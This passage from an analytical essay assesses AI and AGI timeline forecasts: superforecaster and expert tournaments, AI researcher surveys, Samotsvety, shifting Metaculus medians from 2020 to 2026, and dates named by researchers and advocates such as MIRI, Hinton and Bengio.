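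Across all 38 questions, however, the superforecasters and the experts were about equally accurate, partly because the superforecasters did better on climate technology. Direct air capture removed 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the atmosphere in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was 0.32 million and the experts' was 0.60 million. The superforecasters were also closer on the price of green hydrogen. They seem to have doubted rapid change in every field, which made them more accurate on hydrogen but less accurate on AI. Both groups easily beat educated members of the public, but neither group's individual forecasters beat a simple rule that extended the current trend.

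The tournament also asked about AGI, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by a given year that it exists. Hadshar, who wrote up these results with the institute, gives the figures.

| Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | Forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 1% | 20.5% | 74.8% | 27–32 |
| All experts | 3% | 45.5% | 85% | 12–15 |
| Domain experts | 9% | 46% | 87% | 5 |

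The widely quoted gap between 1% and 9% for 2030 therefore depends on five experts' answers. The question stays open until 2030. A second question asked for the date of the first publicly known AI system that could pass a two-hour Turing test against determined judges, answer expert questions in many fields, solve interview-level programming problems and learn the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge from at most 100 hours of play. The superforecasters' median was 2060, with a 90% interval starting in 2035, while the experts' median was 2046, with an interval starting in 2029.

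These numbers depend heavily on the question's wording. In a survey after the tournament, superforecasters gave a 13% chance of AGI by 2070, less than the 20.5% they had given for 2050. The survey used a more demanding definition of AGI, requiring cheap AI that could fully substitute for human labour or change the economy just as deeply. The survey also had more respondents and offered no rewards for accuracy, but it would still be a mistake to treat any one of these figures as the superforecasters' considered view of when AGI will arrive.

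The institute found no significant correlation between people's short-run accuracy and how much existential risk they saw by 2100, so a good record on the resolved questions gives little guidance on whose long-range views of that risk to trust.

### Samotsvety's forecast of January 2023

Eight Samotsvety forecasters met to update their AGI forecasts three months after the tournament closed and less than two months after ChatGPT came out. They gave much higher probabilities than the superforecasters had. On average, they gave AGI a 31% chance by 2030, 63% by 2050 and 81% by 2100. The average year by which they gave AGI a 10% chance was 2026, and the average for a 50% chance was 2041.

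Samotsvety defined AGI as an AI able to pass a Turing test in which the judges try hard to expose it and the human competitors are in the top 5% for general knowledge and can consult experts. The forecasters were to apply this definition in spirit, because they saw that judges might still be able to unmask an AI long after it had become extremely capable and valuable. That caveat has proved sound, since an AI that proves famous theorems could still give itself away in conversation.

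The eight forecasters' 50% dates average 2041, with a median of 2038. Six of the dates fall between 2034 and 2039, and the other two are 2050 and 2060. The previous time the group did this exercise, it gave only a 32% chance by late 2042.

Samotsvety's 10% chance of AGI by 2026 and the superforecasters' figure of under 1% are too close together for a 2026 without AGI to show which group was right, as with the 20% and 3% forecasts compared earlier. The years to 2030 will be more informative. If 2026 ends without AGI, Samotsvety's 10% and its 31% for 2030 imply a 23% chance of AGI by 2030 (0.21 divided by 0.90), compared with about 1% for the superforecasters.

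Samotsvety's members are strong forecasters, but their record comes mostly from questions about geopolitics and technology that resolve within a year. They also noted that members who consider AI important may have been more likely to take part, a selection effect that could also apply to most people who publish AGI dates.

### The surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts surveyed people who publish at leading AI conferences in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. The 2022 survey had 738 respondents from two conferences. For the 2023 survey, the researchers wrote to about 20,000 authors from six publication venues, and 2,778 answered, as Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) report in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*.

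The main question was when, if science continues without major disruption, "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Each respondent gave three pairs of years and probabilities. The researchers fitted a curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. The average curve reached 50% at 2060 in the 2022 survey and at 2047 in the 2023 survey. That date had moved by only one year between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, so the arrival of ChatGPT and GPT-4 evidently changed a lot of minds.

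The 2047 date combines answers to the two question formats mentioned earlier, weighted equally because nobody knows which is more accurate. Respondents asked for years put the 50% date 17 years away, while those asked for probabilities put it 34 years away. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, adds that both fitting the curves and combining them require judgement calls.

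In 2023 the same average also gave a 10% chance of human-level AI by 2027, although AI researchers as a group thought it was probably decades away.

The researchers surveyed were more sceptical about their own job. In 2023, the median respondent gave a 5% chance that machines could fully take over the work of an AI researcher by 2033. This is hard to reconcile with a 10% chance that machines would outdo humans at every task by 2027, which would presumably include AI research. The two figures are not strictly comparable, since the first is a median and the second an average, and different people answered. The 2033 date is still seven years away, but the AI Futures Project now expects AI to be capable of replacing a company's researchers in 2027.

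The surveys also asked when AI would manage specific tasks, and many of the predicted dates have passed. In *Through a Glass Darkly*, Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, compared the forecasts with when AI managed each task. The 2016 respondents forecast well, with six tasks arriving earlier than they had expected and six later, but the 2022 respondents did not forecast well.

| Task | Median date in the 2022 survey | Year achieved |
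|---|---|---|
| Win at the World Series of Poker | 2027 | 2019 |
| Write simple algorithms in Python | 2025 | 2021 |
| Explain its moves in a computer game | 2031 | 2022 |
| Answer questions that have no definite answer | 2032 | 2022 |
| Write a high-school history essay | 2025 | 2023 |

AI had managed nine tasks before their median forecast dates and none after. But no task could have been late yet, because Alexander graded the survey in 2023 and its earliest median date was 2024. The respondents' stated uncertainty is a fairer test. For eight of the nine tasks, they had given a chance of less than 10% that AI would succeed so soon. If their forecasts were well calibrated, that should eventually happen with about three of the 32 tasks on the list.

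Some of the misses reflect inattention more than bad forecasting. AI had already beaten top poker players and written simple Python when the researchers asked about these tasks, so respondents might reasonably have assumed that the researchers meant something harder. That explanation doesn't apply to five other tasks, which respondents had expected to take between four and ten years and which ChatGPT could do about three months after the survey.

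Alexander suspects that people pick a number of years that sounds right for a task's difficulty, whatever year they are asked. Someone who thinks a problem is hard but solvable might say "six years" in 2016 and again in 2022. The data partly support this, since the forecast date for the median task moved three years later in the six years between the surveys. He also found almost no correlation between the order in which respondents expected AI to achieve the tasks and the order in which it did. The task they expected soonest in 2022 was beating the best human players of the video game Angry Birds, which AI had still not done when he wrote.

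Who chose to answer probably explains little of the surveys' error. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that such surveys may overrepresent researchers who are optimistic about their field, but on these tasks the respondents were too pessimistic about AI. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, about 15% of those contacted in 2023 answered, and people who had done their undergraduate study in Asia were underrepresented. Those who had studied there expected human-level AI about eleven years earlier than others did, so a more representative sample would probably have given a slightly earlier date. The *FAQ* also says there is little reason to think the forecasts very reliable, and recommends treating them as rough estimates.

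### Famous mathematics problems

The largest miss in these surveys concerns mathematics. In 2023, respondents thought AI was 27 years away from being able to solve a long-standing open problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each in 2000. By December 2024, after another year of rapid progress, the median forecast among more than 1,000 researchers had moved slightly later, to about 2054, according to the writer Benjamin Todd in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026).

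In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI solution to one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, on the equations that describe fluid flow, and by October AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems, as Todd notes. A machine-verified proof of the Riemann hypothesis, another of the seven, followed in November, according to VentureBeat, and was also produced with the help of AI. The survey's median forecast, made less than two years earlier, was off by 28 years.

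A median alone doesn't show how surprised the respondents should be, because they may have given some probability to an early solution. Two forecasts from 2025 give probabilities by date. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) asked 339 experts about the chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem or substantially help to solve one. The experts gave 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. Todd, who expected faster progress than most, gave 7% by December 2027. A forecaster who gives 7% to something that happens gets a log score of −2.7, almost four times the penalty for saying 50%.

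AI won olympiad gold in July 2025, and within about a year its success on contest problems had carried over to questions that had gone unsolved for decades. Todd says he had expected a larger gap between hard problems with known answers and truly new insights. That was plausible, because contest problems have solutions that a person found in hours, and success on them need not carry over to open problems. In the same month as the olympiad gold, Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, predicted rapid progress on open problems, and the AI critic Gary Marcus dismissed the forecast as "pure fantasy".

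Even forecasts made in 2026 went out of date quickly. In January, the newsletter Planned Obsolescence predicted that AI would not be able to get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. In *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), written five months before the year's end, its author concluded that the prediction was wrong, though the case turned out to be more ambiguous on a closer look. The researchers surveyed in 2023 had expected AI to take 22 years to produce publishable theorems.

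### Todd's scoring of 2026

Todd's October article compares how different types of forecaster did over the previous 18 months. He finds that superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most, and that AI experts underestimated it less. The leaders of AI companies were mostly a little too optimistic. His rule of thumb is that whatever they said would happen in six months took between six and eighteen months.

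Most of the forecasts he scores date from 2025, and many come from the expert panel that Murphy and colleagues ran, which also included superforecasters and members of the public. His results are therefore better evidence about types of forecaster than about the forecasts of 2021 to 2024. But the groups rank in the same order as in the 2022 tournament, where superforecasters also trailed the experts on AI. The same ranking three years later, on different questions, makes it less likely that the 2022 result was a fluke.

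Todd's own forecasts show how large the errors were. FrontierMath is a set of very difficult mathematics problems whose answers a computer can check. In August 2025 Todd predicted that the best AI would score 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, which was higher than most of the panel's forecasts. The best AI scored about 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, he predicted 23% by the end of 2026, but AI reached 53% by the end of 2025.

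People with shorter timelines had forecast FrontierMath results much more accurately. The AI Digest survey at the start of 2025 had 421 respondents, half of whom expected AI to outdo humans at every task by 2030. The respondents' median forecast for the FrontierMath score at the end of 2025 was 40%, and Epoch AI gives the result as 40.7%. Their forecasts were also close on several other benchmarks. Todd forecast a lower FrontierMath score, even though he made his forecast seven months later and for a date a year further off.

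Todd names two mistakes. The first was about the trend in AI progress, which had sped up in 2024. In early 2025 it wasn't clear whether the faster pace would last or progress would slow to its earlier rate. Todd often put his forecasts halfway between the two, which was a sensible hedge, but the faster pace continued. He also gave too little weight to the chance that progress would speed up again.

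Todd's second mistake was to read benchmark scores linearly. If a model's score rises from 2% to 4% over some period, a linear reading predicts that a model at 10% will reach 12% over the next period of the same length. Todd now thinks 20% is the better guess, because steady progress tends to multiply a low score rather than add to it. Scores can't keep doubling up to 100%, so near the top it helps to think in odds of a right answer to a wrong one. Successive doublings of the odds take a model from 50% to 67%, 80% and then 89%. Scores on a benchmark can therefore stay very low for years, then go from a few percent to nearly 100% in a handful of equal steps.

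By the end of 2025 Todd had corrected both mistakes, and he says his forecasts were more accurate afterwards. His forecast of METR's time horizon at 80% reliability was better from the start. He expected six hours by the end of 2026, while most others expected three, which AI reached in April. LEAP's *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines*, which covers the panel's survey of April and May 2026, found that both groups of panellists had raised their expectations of AI's impact over the previous nine months.

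Todd's scoring has its own bias towards finding forecasts too low, because he scored them in October and many are for the end of 2026. By October a forecast could already have proved too low, but not yet too high. His forecast of AI company revenue may still prove too high. The bias hardly matters for FrontierMath, where the gap between 94% and 32% is so large, but it is a reason for caution about "almost everyone". His verdict on company leaders is also looser than the rest, since he gives a rule of thumb rather than a score.

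### What the cautious forecasters got right

The slower forecasts have done best on the economy. In 2025, Todd agreed with most forecasters that AI would not have large effects on GDP or employment by now, and it hasn't. He had written that most of the economy would probably carry on much as normal for a while. He cites no figures to show that the effects have been small, but a large effect would be difficult to miss, even though a small one would be hard to separate from other changes in output and jobs.

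The cautious forecasters deserve less credit than it first appears for predicting ordinary economic growth in 2026, because many people with short timelines predicted it too. Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario had AI assistants doing serious work in 2026 without any acceleration of world growth. The two sides differ in their forecasts for growth much later in the century. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave less than a 3% chance that world output would grow by more than 15% in any year before 2100, while the experts as a group gave 19%.

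AI use at work has spread somewhat faster than forecasters expected. Most of the forecasters Todd compares thought AI would assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the actual figure was 5.7%. That share is still small, which may partly explain why the effect on the economy has also been small.

Forecasts were also too high on some narrower questions. Image classifiers became robust to altered pictures more slowly than the Hypermind forecasters expected. Respondents to the AI Digest survey forecast a score of 88% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, but the result was 80.9%. They also expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem by the end of 2025, but only about 0.6% did. Some of those who gave much higher figures had expected job losses and worries about AI safety to make the issue more prominent,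 but neither did so that year.

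## The Metaculus AGI dates from 2020 to late 2026

The superforecasters and the surveyed researchers gave their AGI dates once, or once every few years. On Metaculus, anyone can sign up to forecast and change their prediction at any time, and the site combines the predictions into a running estimate. Two of its AGI questions have been open since 2020, so they show how opinion moved before and after ChatGPT. Their medians have differed by as much as 15 years, so "the Metaculus date for AGI" means little unless the person quoting it says which question it comes from.

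### What the two questions require

Anthony (2020), in *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, asked when a single AI system would meet four criteria, all of them supposedly easy for a typical college-educated person:

- It passes a Turing test of the kind that would have won the silver medal of the Loebner Prize, a contest in which judges chatted with programs and people and tried to tell them apart.
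- It scores at least 90% on a robust version of the Winograd schema challenge. A Winograd schema is a sentence with an ambiguous pronoun that takes common sense to interpret, such as "the trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big".
- It reaches the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college admissions test, working from images of the pages. Its training data may include fewer than ten SAT exams.
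- It learns the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge from the screen and the standard controls, and explores all 24 rooms after less than 100 hours of play.

The system must also be unified, meaning that it can, for example, explain its reasoning on an SAT problem. This requirement is meant to exclude four separate programs bundled as one.

The second question, Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020), has stricter criteria. Its Turing test lasts two hours and includes images and audio as well as text, and the judges do their best to expose the machine. The system must also be able to control a robot well enough to assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4 racing car from written instructions. It must average 90% on MMLU, the exam benchmark from the Hypermind contest, with at least 75% in every subject. Finally, it must solve 90% of the interview-level problems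 in APPS, a set of programming tasks, at the first attempt. Matthew Barnett, who wrote these criteria, later called them out of date and posted another question based only on a two-hour Turing test with expert judges.

Both questions ask when such a system becomes publicly known. A company that met every criterion in private would not settle either of them.

### The medians

About 20 people had answered the weak question in early 2020. The number had risen to 747 by spring 2023, according to The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*, and is now about 1,800.

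Several people recorded the medians at the time. *Is the world coming to an end in 2033?* (2022), a blog post, repeatedly noted the latest Metaculus date during 2022. Hadshar recorded both medians on the day the 2022 forecasting tournament closed, and *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, gives a median for December 2024. Longterm Wiki kept a copy from spring 2026. Most of the other recent figures come from dated copies of Metaculus. The dates in brackets are the quartiles, the dates by which the crowd gave AGI a 25% and a 75% chance of arriving.

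| Date of reading | Weakly general AI | General AI |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2020 | 2050 | – |
| August 2020 | 2032 | – |
| October 2021 | 2047 | – |
| Early spring 2022 | October 2042 | mid-2057 |
| 18 April 2022 | 2033 | – |
| 19 June 2022 | 9 January 2029 | – |
| July 2022 | 21 March 2029 | 28 June 2036 |
| September 2022 | – | 30 July 2043 |
| 31 October 2022 | 2028 | 2040 |
| 9 December 2022 | 30 October 2027 | – |
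| Spring 2023 | January 2026 | October 2031 |
| December 2024 | – | 2031 (lower quartile 2027) |
| February 2025 | – | 4 April 2030 (10 October 2026 – 18 April 2038) |
| July 2025 | 2 May 2027 (28 December 2025 – 9 May 2030) | – |
| Late October 2025 | 17 October 2027 | June 2033 (13 October 2028 – June 2045) |
| Spring 2026 | 11 April 2028 | – |
| June 2026 | 23 June 2028 (11 November 2026 – March 2032) | February 2033 (20 March 2029 – June 2041) |
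| Second half of 2026 | 3 September 2027 (23 September 2026 – 1 November 2029) | 8 November 2030 (26 March 2028 – October 2036) |

Between spring 2022 and spring 2023, the weak median moved almost 17 years earlier and the general median more than 25. The weak median may have been even earlier for a while. *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10* (Leong, 2023) put it "a little over two years" away on 24 March 2023. The weak median then moved later until mid-2026, when it began to move earlier again. The general median moved slightly earlier, to April 2030 in February 2025, then jumped to June 2033 by that October, and was back at November 2030 in the second half of 2026.

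### What the crowd reacted to in 2022

Most of the jump came before ChatGPT's release. By 31 October 2022, a month before the release, the weak median had already moved about 14 years of its 17-year jump, and the general median about 17 years of its 26-year jump.

The steepest fall came in April. Scott Alexander, writing in *Mantic Monday 4/18/22* (2022), linked it to DALL-E 2, which draws pictures from a description; PaLM, a large language model from Google; and Chinchilla, a paper suggesting that developers had been training their models inefficiently. He found it strange that forecasters had halved their estimate of the time left until AGI, from about 20 years to about 10, in response to news that seemed to him no bigger than four or five other advances of the previous decade.

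A second fall followed in May, after DeepMind presented Gato, a single model that could chat, play Atari games and control a robot arm. One Metaculus forecaster's main doubt had been whether anyone would bother to build one system for both language and games, since researchers might never find the combination interesting. After Gato, this forecaster moved from 2034 to 2026. Part of the fall therefore reflected changed expectations about what researchers would choose to build, much more than about how capable AI was becoming.

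Alexander also worried about an information cascade, in which people copy one another's alarm. Many of the forecasters read LessWrong, where Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, had announced that month that he had become extremely pessimistic. One commenter on *6 Year Decrease of Metaculus AGI Prediction* (2022) pointed out that about 60 new forecasters had joined within a few days, an increase of roughly a fifth. If they had joined because they were alarmed, they could have lowered the median without any existing forecaster changing their mind. The published medians don't show how much of the drop came from these newcomers.

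The way Metaculus calculates its median also spreads a reaction over time. The site gives recent predictions more weight, and a question with *n* forecasters needs roughly √*n* new predictions before its median moves much, or about 17 for 300 forecasters. On the afternoon of 19 April the weak median went from November to June 2032 in under three hours, and two days later it was in January. People logging in one after another to respond to the same news would produce a run of small moves like this.

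### Which criteria AI has met

In spring 2023, the median forecast on the weak AGI question was January 2026, which passed with the question still open. About half of all medians should pass this way, so this miss alone is little evidence of a bad forecast. Some of the lower quartiles have passed too. In May 2023 the crowd gave a 25% chance of arrival by July 2024, which *On the Loebner Silver Prize* described as hard to imagine. In July 2025 it gave a 25% chance of arrival by the end of that year. The lower quartile from the second half of 2026, 23 September, has also passed. These forecasts all concern the same event, so they can't count as separate failures, but since 2023 the crowd has looked somewhat too early by the literal terms of its own question.

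Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, counted three of the four criteria for weak AGI as met in February 2026, according to Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026). He credited GPT-3 with the Winograd schemas, GPT-4 with the SAT and GPT-4.5 with the Turing test, which left only the Atari game.

Two of these are hard to dispute in substance. Crediting GPT-3 may be generous, because the question demands 90% on a hardened version of the Winograd test, but that doubt doesn't apply to the models of 2026. SAT mathematics can't be much of an obstacle for AI that wins gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. But the question allows no more than ten SAT exams in the training data. Companies train on vast amounts of web text, which probably contains more than that, and they don't publish what is in it. Read strictly, the criterion might rule out every leading model,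 however good it is at mathematics.

Mollick's verdict on the Turing test is more doubtful. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025), participants chatted with a person and an AI at the same time for five minutes, then said which was human. They picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time when it was told to adopt a humanlike persona, and Llama 3.1 with the same instructions 56% of the time. GPT-4o, tested as a baseline, got 21%, slightly less than ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s.

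The Loebner finals were much harder. Four judges each questioned a program and a person for 25 minutes, over four rounds, and a program had to fool half of the judges to win silver. Metaculus's administrators have said they read the criterion as an adversarial test with reasonably well-informed judges. Such judges can look for a weakness and keep testing it. They can also catch a program by asking for facts that most people don't know. Steve Worswick, whose chatbot won the bronze medal in 2018, observed that a person asked for the population of Norway would more plausibly answer "no idea".

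Nobody can now win the medal, because the Loebner Prize dropped its judges in 2019 and then ended. Metaculus resolved a separate question, *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal* (2021), as "Ambiguous". Somebody would have to organise an equivalent contest, and AI companies have little to gain from training a model to pass as an ignorant human.

The remaining task is Montezuma's Revenge, a game in which the player collects keys and opens doors. The system must visit all 24 rooms of the first level, though a player can finish the level after visiting only 15, according to *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (2026). In *TopoExplore*, Carlson (2026) tested programs built to explore such games. They reached all 24 rooms in about 60% of runs, after a median of about 42 million frames. At 60 frames a second, that is 194 hours of play, nearly double the limit. The programs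 could also restore saved positions and use information specific to the game, which goes beyond the screen and the controls. They also can't take the SAT, which the same system must be able to do.

A general model might do better. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline to complete levels of unfamiliar games. That test counts actions, but Montezuma's Revenge also requires good timing, so success on the test doesn't guarantee success in the game. The criteria also leave unclear whether a model has learned to play from the screen if it writes a program that explores the game for it.

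The weak question seems to remain open mainly because no one has run the two awkward tests on one model and published the results. Combining the required abilities in one system is a smaller obstacle than it was before Gato, since the leading models now handle text and images together. Some 2026 system could plausibly meet every criterion with modest extra training, but that guess isn't enough to resolve the question.

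The general question's written criteria are probably within reach. GPT-4 averaged 86.4% on MMLU in 2023, and interview problems are easier than the programming contests AI has done well in since. But companies rarely publish a score for each MMLU subject, and nobody seems to have shown a general AI system assembling the Ferrari. The two-hour Turing test is also harder than any test Jones and Bergen ran.

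80,000 Hours called this definition too strict, because robotics lags behind the rest of AI, and also too loose, because it includes nothing about long projects or new scientific ideas. They warned that an AI could therefore meet it and still be unable to help automate research. Instead, AI is now producing new mathematics without having met either definition. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* describes Metaculus's bar as lower than that of many AGI definitions. That makes sense for the range of abilities it covers, but AI has not reached this bar any sooner than the higher ones.

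### Whether the medians drifted predictably

A forecaster who expects to hold a different view next year should adopt it now. More exactly, today's probability for an event by a fixed date should equal the average of the probabilities the forecaster might hold later, weighted by how likely each is:

*p*(now) = expected value of *p*(later)

Suppose someone gives 50% to AGI by 2040 and thinks there is an 80% chance that next year's news will raise this to 60%. In the other 20% of cases, the news must lower it to 10%, since 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.5. A forecast can therefore make frequent small moves in one direction if it makes rare large ones in the other. A forecaster whose moves can be expected to go one way on average is miscalibrated. The rule applies to probabilities for fixed dates and only loosely to medians, which move later as time passes without the event.

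By this standard, the jump of 2022–2023 looks bad, but how bad depends on the starting probability, which can't be read from the old medians. Suppose the crowd in early 2022 gave a 5% chance to weakly general AI by January 2026. A year later it gave 50%. A calibrated forecaster should go from 5% to 50% at most one time in ten, because otherwise the average later forecast would be above 5%. If the starting figure was 2%, the limit is one in twenty-five.

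Even so, the forecast moved in the wrong direction on this particular question. The question had not resolved by January 2026, so for that date the early 2022 crowd gets a Brier score of 0.0025, if the 5% is right, and the crowd that had seen GPT-4 gets 0.25. This weakens the case for treating the jump as a correction. AI did progress faster than people expected in 2022, as the benchmark forecasts showed, but the crowd applied that lesson to a question that also depended on a defunct chatbot contest.

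Extrapolating the drift did not produce useful forecasts, which suggests that it was not predictable. In the discussion under *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10*, one reader fitted a straight line to the general median since 2020. The median had been getting earlier by 5.5 years per year, and at that rate the predicted AGI date would meet the current date on 9 October 2025. A line fitted only to forecasts from 2022 onward gave a rate of 16 years per year and an AGI date of 31 October 2023. Another reader noticed that the median had drifted later throughout 2021, a year of strong results for large models, before reversing, and could think of no event that explained the timing.

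Yudkowsky claimed some credit for foresight. In April 2022 he had mocked the crowd for moving its forecast five years on evidence that hadn't changed his view at all, implying that it would have to move again, and it did. A critic replied that the medians were too volatile for this to count as much of a prediction, and gave an 80% chance of a five-year fall in the general median within three years and an 85% chance of a five-year rise. Both happened within months. The median went from June 2036 in July 2022 to July 2043 in September, and later fell back to March 2038.

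Those swings are better evidence of a fault than the one big jump is. The crowd's forecast moved seven years later in two months and then mostly moved back, though the forecasters learned nothing that would have justified both moves. Forecasts that keep moving without converging reflect noise or a change in who is forecasting.

Metaculus also asked what AGI date top forecasters would expect in July 2022. The crowd's median answer was May 2035, and the question resolved at June 2030. The crowd was about five years too late, which fits a surprise better than a drift that everyone expected.

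The slippage of the weak median after 2023 is easier to explain, because it seems to reflect little more than months passing without AGI. In July 2025, the weak forecast gave a 25% chance of arrival by 28 December 2025. Once that date had passed, and with no other news, the new median should have been the old 62.5th percentile (0.25 plus half of 0.75), which lay somewhere in 2028. The actual medians in spring and June 2026 were April and June 2028, which fits this calculation and gives little reason to think AGI was receding.

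The passage of time alone doesn't explain the changes in the general question's median. It slipped by more than three years between February and October 2025, well before the forecast's lower quartile date had passed. By the second half of 2026, it was back within seven months of its February 2025 date. The weak question's median also ended close to where it started, moving from 30 October 2027 in December 2022 to 3 September 2027 after nearly four years of unusually fast progress.

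### What the medians are worth

Part of the problem is that forecasters have little at stake. Metaculus awards points for accuracy but no money, the weak question is due to close on 1 January 2200, and most forecasters have little reason to expect their predictions to be scored soon. Giving a confident date can also signal which group a forecaster belongs to. The forecasters are also self-selected, and 80,000 Hours thinks they are unusually interested in AI. That may be why their 2031 median for general AI in spring 2023 was so much earlier than Samotsvety's 2041 or the surveyed researchers' 2047, although the definitions differ too.

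The forecasts also contradict one another. *Do short timelines impact the tractability of 80k's advice* called it puzzling that weak AI was expected 11 years before general AI, but superintelligence only about ten months after the first AGI. The gap between weak and general AI has since narrowed, but the forecasts still imply that superintelligence will come before general AI. In the second half of 2026, Metaculus users expected superintelligence 28 months after weakly general AI. Adding this to the September 2027 date for weakly general AI gives January 2030, ten months before the date for an AI that can build a model car. Medians from different groups can't strictly be added, and only 357 people had answered the superintelligence question, but it is hard to believe that anyone would knowingly hold this combination of views.

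Defenders of the site reply that its users are almost all unpaid volunteers with thousands of questions to keep up to date. At one point only 601 users had more than 1,000 points, which a user could earn by forecasting on six questions. The defenders say that users know about the contradictions and fix them where there is prize money or news interest. On this view, the medians are a rough average of the opinions of interested and fairly well-informed people, and comparing them from year to year is still useful. 80,000 Hours adds that Metaculus has done well on near-term political and economic events, but doubts that this carries over to AGI.

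This defence is fair, but it only supports using the medians as a decent record of when informed opinion changed. That was mostly in the spring and summer of 2022, before the general public had noticed anything. The medians are much weaker as estimates of when AGI will arrive, and the crowd has moved them by well over a year or two for no good reason.

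## Dates named by researchers, company leaders and governance advocates, 2022–2024

In spring 2023, when the Metaculus median for general AI was 2031, prominent scientists and campaigners began asking governments to act on AI. Much of what they published gives no date for advanced AI. The years they did give were mostly no earlier than the Metaculus median. The earliest dates came largely from people who ran AI companies, and some of those dates have now arrived.

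### Appeals without a date

The best-known appeal was the Future of Life Institute's open letter of 22 March 2023, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. Its signatories, more than 27,000 by early May, asked AI companies to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and governments to impose a moratorium if the companies refused. They also asked for regulators dedicated to AI, tracking of large computing clusters, audits, liability for harm and public money for safety research.

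They based their argument on the present, when AI systems were "becoming human-competitive at general tasks", companies were racing one another, and nobody could reliably control the systems they were building. Someone who expected AGI in 2060 could have signed the letter, and its signatories had very different expectations. They included Elon Musk, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, and Gary Marcus, who two years later dismissed a forecast of rapid AI progress in mathematics as fantasy. Still, an immediate pause makes most sense if the next generation of models might be dangerous, or if good rules would take so long to write that work had to start at once. The letter gives no probability for either.

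The one-sentence extinction statement of 30 May 2023, printed in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), reads in part "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it. It gives no date and doesn't need one, because governments prepare for pandemics without knowing when the next will come. Dan Hendrycks, the centre's director, said it was "not too early to put guardrails in place", which suggests he didn't expect the danger within a year or two.

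### What MIRI meant by "soon"

In January 2024, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded in 2000, announced that it would now probably put policy and public communication first (MIRI, 2024). It had spent most of the previous two decades on technical alignment research and building the field. MIRI wanted an international agreement to halt progress toward smarter-than-human AI or, failing that, an "off switch", meaning the legal and technical means to impose a halt later.

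According to the main text, humanity will develop such AI "soon". According to a footnote, this meant that AGI might well be only a few years away and no longer seemed likely to be thirty or more years away. In an autumn 2023 poll of most of MIRI's researchers, which used one of the Metaculus definitions, the median estimate was 9 years and the mean was 14.6. Most answers were under ten years, but one was 52. The median corresponds to about 2032, slightly later than the Metaculus crowd's date for general AI.

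MIRI changed its strategy because its staff had lost hope that anyone would find a technical solution in time, and because the public and officials had taken warnings about extinction more seriously than MIRI expected. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) gives the same two reasons. A new date was not the main reason. Staff already had short timelines, though GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 made some of them more pessimistic. In the announcement, MIRI conceded that policy efforts "seem very unlikely to save us", but rated every other plan as even less likely to work.

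Whether alignment will be solved "in time" depends on how long both AGI and alignment will take. Someone who thinks alignment needs five years can be fairly relaxed about AGI in 2032, but someone who thinks it needs fifty should worry even about AGI in 2045. Readers who discussed MIRI's announcement disagreed mostly about alignment. One thought researchers might solve it within ten years, since perhaps only ten to twenty people had ever tried an original approach. A commenter defending the new strategy said government intervention would look much less attractive without the premise that alignment would come too late. A prediction about the difficulty of alignment therefore mattered to the decision at least as much as one about AGI, and the forecasting record to 2026 can't show whether that prediction was right.

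### Hinton and Bengio

Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks underlies modern AI, left Google in May 2023 to speak freely about its dangers. He had once thought AI would take up to 50 years to outsmart people, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *The ‘Godfather of A.I.’ Now Warns of Its Dangers*. On 3 May, according to Improve the News' *Geoffrey Hinton*, he gave a range of 5 to 20 years. In an interview carried by Technology Times, he also said he "wouldn't rule out a year or two", or 100 years.

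Hinton, the most famous of the scientists warning about AI, put the chance that AI would become smarter than people within 20 years at 0.5 in a 2024 lecture, Analytics India Magazine reported. His forecast was fairly ordinary for his profession, since it places even odds around 2044, three years before the 2047 date from the 2023 survey of AI researchers, although the definitions differ.

Bengio gave the most precise range. He had previously thought human-level AI was decades or centuries away. In August 2023, he changed his estimate to "5 to 20 years with 90% confidence", or 2028 to 2043, in *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, 2023). If he split the remaining 10% evenly between earlier and later dates, he gave a 5% chance of arrival before August 2028, so the absence of human-level AI in 2026 is hardly any evidence against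 his forecast.

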